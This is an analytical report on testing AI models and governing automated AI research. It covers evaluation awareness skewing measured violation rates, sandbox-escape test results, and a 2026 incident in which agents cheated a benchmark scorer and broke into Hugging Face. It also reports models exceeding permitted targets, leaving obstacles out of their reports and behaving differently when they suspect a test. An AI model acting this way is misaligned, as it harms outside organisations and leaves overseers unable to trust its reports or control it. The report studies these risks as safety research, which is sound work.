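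A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a trend. Suppose a model breaks a rule 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects 80% of its tests, researchers will measure a violation rate of

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%.

If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects it is being tested in 98% of its tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.2%. The company would see a fivefold improvement, although the new model is just as likely as the old one to break the rule when it thinks the situation is real.

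Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a model). A model could solve most of these scenarios only by getting out of the sandbox. The share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell steeply, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

The models' growing suspicion that they were being tested could explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 and still did almost as well, at 3.3%. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5 in June.

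Researchers can also try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's work on an earlier model. Anthropic found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with awareness of tests or monitoring, and steered the model away from them. The model then cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it and with harmful instructions from developers, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is moderately good news, since those three tendencies matter most for loss of control. But the method may not remove all of a model's suspicion, and nobody knows whether the result holds for later models that suspect tests more often.

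GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks tests are becoming more misleading, so he takes equal scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how much it is losing.

According to the same system card, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. That is a nuisance in ordinary office work, but in research it could lead a company to train its next model with a method that doesn't work. For example, an agent might report that a new training method makes models more honest without mentioning that it had to throw out a third of the runs.

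### The July attack on Hugging Face

Real incidents provide a check on the tests. The best documented is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and how they reasoned, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, and several of its models had been involved in the break-in.

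The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheated answers. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

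This incident combined several conditions from the table. Many copies worked for days, and for much of that time nobody was following them closely. In effect, the agents ran a research project on how to fool a scorer. OpenAI's earlier tests of these models didn't lead the company to prevent this. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

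Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2.

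According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company tightened the isolation of its training systems and raised its alignment thresholds during a two-week pause in some of its training. Failing an alignment evaluation can now also keep a model from being used inside OpenAI. The reliability of these tests therefore matters more, since passing now lets a model into the company's own systems.

### Two tests of the same model

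OpenAI also based a new test on the incident, which measures whether a model stays within its permitted targets when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond them in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. If a company can learn from each incident in this way, it has good reason to hope that its testing will keep up with newer models.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested something similar and got the opposite ranking. In its simulations, Astra completed an attack on outsiders' software, which its task didn't permit, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Some of this difference probably comes from skill, since a model has to be both willing and able to complete such an attack. That is still a serious problem, because a more capable model can do more damage even if it is no more willing.

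A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests that Astra may have recognised OpenAI's test as a trap. OpenAI had taken some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second answer in the software around them, where the model wasn't supposed to look. Another post, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card*, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign. Neither post shows that Astra was pretending. OpenAI may simply have trained Astra well against the kind of misconduct it had just seen, and less well against a different kind.

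Either explanation would be a problem if it applied to an automated researcher. A company would have expected Astra to stay within its instructions if it relied on the first test, but not if it relied on the second. An automated researcher would have many more ways to exceed its instructions than either test covered.

### What the incidents don't show about intent

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the July attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, so the attack may not show that they wanted freedom or power. A commenter on a forum copy of the Planned Obsolescence post suggests that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to pass messages, hide information or influence the evaluator, without having any further aim.

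In Anthropic's case the tests were misconfigured, so a model might have attacked a real organisation because it thought it was part of the exercise. Evaluation awareness is therefore also a worry in ordinary use, because a model that often suspects it is being tested may sometimes mistake a real system for a fake one.

Astra attacked outsiders much less often when the UK AI Security Institute told it that anything not on the list was out of bounds, so unclear instructions probably explain part of its behaviour. But the institute also found that Astra often identified the task's limits in its reasoning before exceeding them.

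METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents in much more depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants them to find out whether agents actively deceived people and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Six days was enough to establish much of what the agents did, but knowing the cause matters more for predicting what later models will do.

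An innocent motive for tampering with a scorer would also be less reassuring in a research agent. The agent's task is to produce results that score well, and people use those scores to judge whether the next model is safe. Even if the agent tampered only to finish its task, it could hide a dangerous fault in that model.

### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. It means that there is evidence for the risk, but with serious limitations.

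They looked at eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three authors separately rated each study on three questions: whether it measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They judged six of the properties weakly plausible. The evidence on copying was contradictory, so they labelled it "speculative". They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

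No study did well on the third question. Uuk and colleagues point out that perhaps no responsible study can do well on it for the most dangerous properties, because researchers won't let a model really escape to see what it does. In that case, the evidence might stay weak however dangerous the models became.

Artificial settings only partly explain the low ratings. Under the review's rules, a study supports the top rating, "highly plausible", if it gets a good mark on two of the three questions and doesn't fail the other. A study with a somewhat artificial setting could therefore have reached that rating by doing well on the first two questions, but no study that found evidence of a dangerous property did. In studies of deception, for instance, it often wasn't clear whether a model was pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern that the prompt suggested.

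The rules also give no weight to agreement between studies. The evidence on strategic deception comes from seven assessments, yet the verdict is no stronger than for properties with far fewer. Seven imperfect studies that mostly agree should count for more than one if their weaknesses differ, but not for much more if they all rely on the same kind of artificial prompt.

A bigger limitation is the review's age. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models it covers date from mid-2025 or earlier. Its verdict on situational awareness already depended on how strict the scoring was, ranging from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". That verdict now looks out of date, because some models regularly recognize when they are being tested. The Hugging Face attack also came too late for the review. Although it wasn't a controlled study, agents cheated and covered their tracks on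 real systems, which none of the experiments could show.

The review also leaves out passive loss of control, the gradual handover of decisions to AI. Much of the argument about lost time concerns this kind of loss, so the judgment "weakly plausible" doesn't apply to that argument.

The criticism of unrealistic experiments applies to reassuring results too. If a model's deception in an artificial scenario is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use, so is its honesty. Uuk and colleagues are right to recommend more realistic tests and more reporting of incidents, since both sides of the debate need them.

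### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For an automated researcher, the company would have to specify the model, how many copies run, how long they work, what they can change and who reviews their work. A case for 100 agents that suggest experiments wouldn't cover 10,000 agents that edit the training code.

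The main argument could take two forms. In the first, the company shows that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Researchers can test this by telling a model to get past the safeguards and seeing how often it succeeds. The test is useful only if the model really tries, and the argument weakens as models become more capable.

In the other form, the company shows that the model wouldn't try. This argument could still hold if the model became more capable, but it depends much more on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real work. OpenAI calls alignment its primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer, so it relies heavily on this form.

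Tests alone can't supply enough evidence for the second form. At 30,000 runs a day, the agents would do about 11 million runs a year. By the same rule as before, a company would need about 33 million clean test runs to be 95% confident of a rate below one serious violation a year. If independent safeguards stopped 99% of violations before they did harm, the company would need about 330,000 clean runs, a much more practical number. But it would have to show that the safeguards also stop 99% of deliberate sabotage, which is harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. It could test this by having a model insert sabotage into real research and counting how much of it the reviewers find.

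The case would also need evidence that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. The company could compare the model's behavior in tests with logs of its everyday work, and repeat the tests with that detection suppressed. If the three sets of results differed, the company should trust the most worrying one until it understood why. It would also have to check the agents' reports against what the agents did, because a report that contained an unintentional error or left out an obstacle could lead people to approve an unsafe successor.

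Finally, before testing an automated researcher, the company should say which results would make it withdraw the case, because afterwards it will have a very useful model that it will want to put to work. Mowshowitz asks what results would have changed Anthropic's hacking and biology ratings of Mythos 5.2, and he can't find an answer.

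## Whether the danger threshold has been moved

People who warn about AI are asked which results would make them withdraw the warning. Some critics suspect that no result would, because they think the people giving the warnings move the danger threshold whenever a model passes it.

The charge is that people first said AI would become dangerous at some level of ability, then moved the threshold to automated AI research after models reached that level without a catastrophe. If so, the new threshold deserves less trust, because its supporters would probably move it again.

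Statements that put the threshold at the automation of AI research became common between 2024 and 2026. For example, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) puts the "critical point" where AI systems become better than top human engineers at improving their own capabilities. But the view's growing popularity doesn't show that anyone changed their mind to escape the evidence.

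### Who makes the charge

The clearest published criticisms resemble the charge that the threshold has been moved, but each leaves out part of it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) comes closest. It objects to people who explain the missing intelligence explosion as "merely a question of reaching a critical capability threshold", and argues that humans still define the search space and the measure of success even when models improve through self-play. But if people still control those steps, the loop that Good described in 1965 hasn't started, and supporters of his idea can reasonably say that nobody has tested their prediction yet.

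Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, makes a different complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that the loudest warnings oversold generative AI and made the companies that build it more powerful, and he fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives. His charge of exaggeration would stand even if everybody had kept to the same threshold since 1965.

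In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize's three founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), criticize Yudkowsky and Soares in particular. They point out that the two did not foresee language models or predict that AI as able as today's would be easy to make friendly. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares always respond to new evidence by arguing that their theory was compatible with it, which makes it "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact". This mainly accuses the two of vagueness, which is almost the opposite of accusing them of naming a definite threshold and then moving it.

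### Barnett's post on human values

Two years earlier, Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made a more detailed case about a different shift. It argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, should admit that one part of alignment had turned out easier than they expected.

The old worry was that people would give a powerful AI a goal that left something out, and that the AI would pursue it literally. Soares illustrated this in a 2017 talk with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what its users meant. Barnett argued that anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's, though he didn't claim that it cared about people.

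MIRI usually replies that it always expected a powerful AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part is getting the AI to care. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be bad at understanding, but he thinks its researchers expected two hard problems: writing down a function that judges outcomes as well as a person does, and making an AI pursue it. He quotes Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett thinks GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first problem and left the second open.

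The quotations support Barnett on what MIRI people wrote. One reader who reviewed the post agreed that "we updated our beliefs" between about 2007 and 2023, and found much of the early commentary defensive. A year later, Barnett said his careless language had led many readers to think he was accusing MIRI of something else. He restated his point as a claim about behaviour, saying that language models don't usually follow instructions with the disastrous literalness people had imagined.

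The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 complicate that point. In trying to fool a scoring program, they pursued a stand-in for the goal far past what their makers intended, though they hadn't misread an instruction as the broom did. Some of Barnett's critics had expected this kind of problem to return as systems became more capable.

Even if Barnett is right that people now consider a different part of alignment hard, he hasn't shown that anyone changed the level of ability at which they expected to lose control.

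### What people wrote, and when

People were describing the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous well before the current debate. Earlier sections introduced everyone in this table except the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

| Date | Who | Where they put the danger |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Yudkowsky | AI that can improve AI, with a likely jump once it can do AI theory |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky | A machine that can build a smarter version of itself, which can do the same |
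| 2014 | Bostrom | A "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly |
| 2018 | Christiano | No single point; AI transforms the economy step by step before the most powerful systems arrive |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | Highly capable systems that plan and understand their strategic position, if several other things are also true |
| 2022 | Cotra | Systems that understand their own training, once companies use many copies of them to automate research |
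| 2023 | First policies of Anthropic and OpenAI | Models that can copy themselves and keep running; OpenAI grouped this with AI research |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Automated AI research |
| March 2025 | Hastings-Woodhouse | AI better than top engineers at improving AI |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | Acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less |

In both the oldest and newest entries, the danger point is AI that improves AI. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a process good at developing other processes would either stall or "FOOM" (take off explosively) when turned on itself. His report, announced in MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), starts from Good's thesis and tries to make it more precise. *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*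 quotes a passage by Bostrom in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself, which might then design an even better one.

How people expect this to happen has changed a lot, however. The older writing mostly imagines one program rewriting its own code. Today's version has thousands of copies of a model working alongside people at a company to build the next model. The threshold is also lower. Good imagined a machine that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity, whereas Anthropic's current threshold requires only that the pace of AI progress double. If anything, people have moved the danger point closer to the present, contrary to the charge that they keep postponing it.

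### Four replies

The simplest reply to the charge is that automated research was part of the argument from the start, and the table shows this for Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That reply doesn't work for writers who tied the danger to a different capability, so the entries from 2018 to 2023 need a different defence.

One is that a necessary condition isn't a sufficient one. Carlsmith's 2021 report is a good example, because it gave a probability for each step. He put the chance that people could build the systems he described by 2070 at 65%. He then estimated the chance of each further step, given the ones before it: strong incentives to build them (80%), much greater difficulty in building aligned ones than tempting misaligned ones (40%), some of them seeking power in very damaging ways (65%), that leading to humanity's permanent disempowerment (40%), and the result being an existential catastrophe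 (95%). Multiplied together, these give

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

If the systems are certain to arrive, the first factor becomes 1 and the product rises to about 8%. Carlsmith therefore thought that a world with such systems would most likely avoid this catastrophe. Today's best models can plan, know a good deal about their situation and outperform most experts at some tasks, so they may come close to his description. Even if they do, a few years with them would most likely pass without a disaster, based on his figures.

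Different people also held different views, and a critic who treats those views as one position can see a retreat that no individual made. If one person worried about self-copying in 2023 and another worried about automated research in 2025, neither has moved the threshold. A commenter on *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* makes this complaint about the essay, which treats the people who worry about AI as a single movement. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities, while Christiano expected gradual progress. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Christiano considers runaway self-improvement possible but thinks AI is more likely to become useful for AI research gradually, which could give people a chance to intervene.

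Finally, people should move a threshold when they learn something. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who seemed to him to have made something like an advance prediction of it. He still doubted that the same design would reach human level with 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion training samples. People who revise a threshold should do as he did and name the evidence, say whose view it supports, and say how far it changes their own.

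The company policies of 2023 are the clearest case of a threshold that moved. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced self-copying with AI research as its threshold. No public test had then shown a model that could reliably copy itself and survive without help, so Anthropic didn't make the change to escape a failed prediction.

### When would the argument fail?

Critics can accept all four replies and still object that the argument can't be tested unless it names a date or an AI ability by which the danger should have appeared. If every year without incident only means that models haven't reached the real threshold, such years can never count against the argument.

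When astronomers predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth, they can also say where it should be next month, and a wrong position would undermine the forecast. Someone who is confident that AI will escape control should likewise be able to say something about the years just before. A common defence of forecasts that leave this out is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves, for example, but can predict that it will win. That is true of chess because the rules and past games establish who will win.

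A commenter on the forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That may well be true, and if so, it would justify preparing for behaviour nobody has seen. But these arguments still depend on premises about how training shapes a model's goals, and researchers can test some of those on weaker models.

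Probability theory also limits what people can count as evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of losing control at 30%, and thinks there is an even chance of an alarming incident in the next year. If an incident would raise the estimate to 40%, then a year without one has to lower it to 20%, since

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%.

If each incident makes a person more worried about AI, each year without one should make them less worried, however dangerous AI actually is.

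Barnett and colleagues make a similar accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts cases of misbehaviour, such as blackmail by a Claude model in a test. But they call a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its developer repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office.

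The comparison with a coworker is unfair in one respect, because nobody trained the coworker by rewarding friendly-looking behaviour millions of times. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a model's assurances prove little. But good behaviour in millions of ordinary tasks is more than an assurance, and it should count for something if misbehaviour counts as evidence.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between an AI too weak to take over and one that would succeed. They expect AI systems to spend time in between, like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. If there is such a period, a theory of AI takeover ought to make predictions about it that people could check while they could still correct the systems.

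Some of the people in the table have made predictions that could prove wrong. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, which his 2018 essay defined as world output doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), compared with roughly 3% now. If a laboratory's AI set off one-year doublings while the rest of the economy was still growing at 3%, he would have been wrong. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous was happening while people still had time to test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments.

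Yudkowsky's 2008 claim could also prove wrong, and so far it looks doubtful. He thought a process turned on itself was extremely unlikely to produce anything like human-scale progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. Yudkowsky could answer that people still direct the research, so the process hasn't been fully turned on itself. That is a fair answer, but then his claim doesn't cover the years of partial automation that today's thresholds are meant for.

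In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky proposed that both sides write down how much they expect additional intelligence to yield, so that each could state which models past observations rule out. Economists have since begun this work by estimating r and σ. The work would let people test the claim that AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Almost nobody, with Carlsmith a partial exception, has written down comparable numbers for the separate question of whether that acceleration leads to a loss of control.

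### A test for an improper move

To fully support the charge that someone moved the threshold improperly, a critic must show four things: the person said that some ability would be enough, or nearly enough, for catastrophe; models reached it; the person then named a later danger point; and the person did not admit the change.

| Earlier claim | Enough for catastrophe? | Reached? | Same author moved? | Admitted? |
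|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, self-improving AI | Nearly | No | No | |
| Yudkowsky, understanding English (2010) | Loosely | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Bostrom, seed AI | Only under some conditions | No | No | |
| Christiano, gradual takeoff | No | In part | No | |
| Carlsmith, planning and strategic awareness | No | Perhaps | No | |
| Cotra, situational awareness | Only with automated research and no countermeasures | In part | No | |
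| Anthropic, self-copying | No, it called for safeguards | In part, in tests | Yes | Yes |

The charge of moving the danger threshold fails for Cotra. In her 2022 essay's scenario, people lose control only after a company has put many copies of a model that understands its situation to work on research. Because the essay is best known for its warning about such models, and models now often recognise tests, her danger point might seem to have already passed without disaster. In November 2026 she argued that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for accelerated research, which is consistent with the role that automated research already played in her 2022 scenario.

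The critics' best evidence is a 2010 exchange that Barnett's post quotes. A commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said and that he would try to remember it. Language models now understand English very well, but they don't control Earth's destiny.

The remark was a casual reply to somebody else's sentence, and "modestly harder" allows for some delay. But it fits what MIRI people expected at the time. Bensinger later wrote that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would get this good at language so early, before matching people at general science, and called it an update to some of their models. Barnett suspects that they had expected good language understanding to arrive only just before AGI, too late to help align it. So they did expect one ability to arrive much closer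 to the danger than it did, and one of them admitted it. The remaining criticism is that this didn't make them noticeably less confident about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares might have good reasons for that, but it is fair for readers to ask what they are.

The test gives a mixed result for MIRI's writing on human values. MIRI's researchers treated specifying values as one hard problem among others, so by their account solving it would not have made AI safe. Barnett also says that their current arguments matter far more than whether they were wrong ten years ago. That applies to the whole dispute. If Yudkowsky had moved his threshold five times, that would be a reason to discount his judgement, but it would not weaken the argument that faster research leaves too little time for oversight. Many people who make that argument never shared his other views.

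A clearer test may be coming, because some people have now made specific predictions. Salvaggio reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest. Crossing Anthropic's own threshold only triggers more safeguards, so a year without incident afterwards would not show that the threshold was wrong. But anyone who has described a doubling of the pace of progress as the point where people start to lose control should expect to see signs of it, such as faults that stay unfixed for longer or staff who can no longer explain the company's experiments. If no such signs appear and the same people then say the real danger begins at five times the old pace, they will have moved the threshold, as the critics accuse them of doing, unless they openly admit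 that the lower figure was wrong.

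## What should happen at the threshold

If Anthropic's models meet the company's threshold for AI research, its policy calls for more logging, safety research and outside review, but not for a stop. Others have proposed different responses, some much stricter.

### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, leading scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They proposed five red lines. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. Improving itself includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

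The group wanted governments to register large training runs, and it wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. An international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

The wording covers what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself unprompted would cross the line even if it never made a copy. But a company could hand nearly all of its research to AI without crossing the line, as long as a person approved each new model and helped a little, whether or not that person understood the work.

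*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) is more useful on this second problem. It combines two thresholds for the automation of AI research with four minimum safeguards, which apply once AI agents do a significant part of AI development or significantly speed it up. For example, developers should still understand how they train and test their systems after automating that work, and should be able to detect AI agents that misuse the company's computing power. The thresholds also give developers and governments a shared way to describe how far automation has gone, which is useful when every company measures it differently.

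### The 2026 calls to pace AI research

On 28 July 2026, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was published by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

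The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of ...". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. The letter leaves open when anyone should use the tools, which probably made it easier to sign.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read three claims into the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They find the first claim better supported than the second. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a follow-up by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that the government specify thresholds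 at which automation is likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Under Greenblatt's rough conversion, if overall progress is running at twice its old pace, research output must be about 2.5 times its old level, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. To return to the old pace by reallocation alone, a company would have to move 60% of its research effort, counting staff, AI agents and chips for experiments. The Beijing group wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Spending a third would only bring a doubled pace down to about 1.4 times the old pace, even if the company had spent nothing on safety before.

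According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

OpenAI also called that month for safety cases before frontier training runs, which is earlier than in most company policies. The timing makes sense for automated research because a new model can start work inside the laboratory long before its release. But before training there is no model to test, so the company would have to argue from older models and a forecast of the new model's capabilities. Evidence from older models may not apply to the new one.

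Some critics want much tighter restrictions on development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, recommends requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that this doesn't address catastrophic risks, and that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment.

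Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself, also wants to act sooner. In his November lectures, republished in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down later, when it matters more. Fist and Khan aren't yet sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, such as delayed cures for diseases. They would start with preparations worth making even if the risk turns out to be small.

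### Telling routine work from self-improvement

Any rule about automated research has to distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI tools. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, started a project on this in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant. The institute noted that no agreed signals exist for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In the project's first article, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

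Looking at configurations is sensible because the same model can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. A model poses less risk when it can only suggest changes to a training program than when it can also start the training run and grade the result.

A Chinese commentary in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) has a more detailed scheme, with five levels:

| What the AI does | What the developer must do |
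|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limit its resources and permissions, and submit to outside tests |
| Does most of the research and development | Get a special licence and accept continuous audits |
| Runs the whole loop of self-improvement | Never leave it unsupervised; use the strictest security and joint international evaluation |

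The scheme also has four gates, which control what a system may change, what resources it may use, who evaluates it and who approves its deployment. The evaluation gate would keep one system from proposing a change, making it and then judging whether it worked.

The levels are still hard to apply. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, which suggests the third level. But AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, and a regulator might reasonably call that "most of the research".

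Dean Ball, who distinguishes weak from strong recursion, fears that such rules would penalise ordinary work. In Hyperdimensional, he compares the debate to the climate movement, which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to treating energy use in general as a disease. He also says every leading company relies on AI for its safety work, including monitoring agents and alignment research, so a ban on using AI to improve AI could make safety much harder to achieve.

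This is a strong objection to a general ban, but none of the proposals above would impose one. The Beijing line permits AI assistance that people approve, the lowest Chinese level has no restrictions, and Fist and colleagues would target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm. The greater danger is that a regulator would draw the line badly. For example, a licence requirement for any system that "does most of the research" might also cover the automated alignment research that Ball wants to protect.

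The next table compares five of the proposals that would require developers to act. The last column gives a rough judgement of each proposal's main drawback.

| Proposal | Trigger | Required action | Who verifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | AI that can improve itself without human approval and help | Don't build it | Governments, with an international audit | Countries that fail the audit lose market access |
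| Amodei, first step | None; applies now | Admit embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Risk of leaking trade secrets |
| OpenAI | A planned frontier training run | Make a safety case first | Depends on who judges the case | Delay before every large run |
| Fist and colleagues | A threshold of severe risk | Shift resources to safer work | Government, using company data | Slower gains in capability |
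| Huxiu | How much of the loop AI runs | Safeguards that rise with each level | Outside testers and auditors | Licences and audits for advanced research |

### What companies and governments have done

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best-documented step towards embedded evaluators. They began a month before Amodei's pledge and ended in October. They show that a company can give outsiders this kind of access, but the arrangement was temporary. Salvaggio describes the resulting report as commissioned by Anthropic, and METR as having close ties to the industry. METR took no payment, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access may still be reluctant to upset it.

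OpenAI's tests for self-improvement have had less outside scrutiny than its other tests. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. Biology and hacking each had at least two external evaluators.

Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* recounts that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and again in September after an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI was responding to an incident both times, not to a threshold for automated research, but the pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop by itself, at least for a few weeks.

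The law requires much less. Chan and colleagues reviewed reporting rules including California's and New York's AI safety laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and concluded in September that they either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which measurements to report. A month later, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research AI does or how much computing power companies give to AI-directed experiments. A government that wanted to act at a threshold would therefore have to rely largely on what companies chose to disclose.

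Chan and colleagues recommend standard reports to governments and auditors. They also suggest considering resident supervisors like those in American nuclear plants, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways for data centres to pause particular AI research workloads.

### A line that people can enforce

A regulator needs a threshold that both sides can check, but such a threshold may measure the wrong thing. The critic of OpenAI's policy proposes basing one on a paper that NeurIPS accepts, which might take a good researcher about two months to write without AI. Outsiders could check that fairly easily. But a company could speed up its research through cleaner training data or fewer failed runs without ever submitting that work to a conference.

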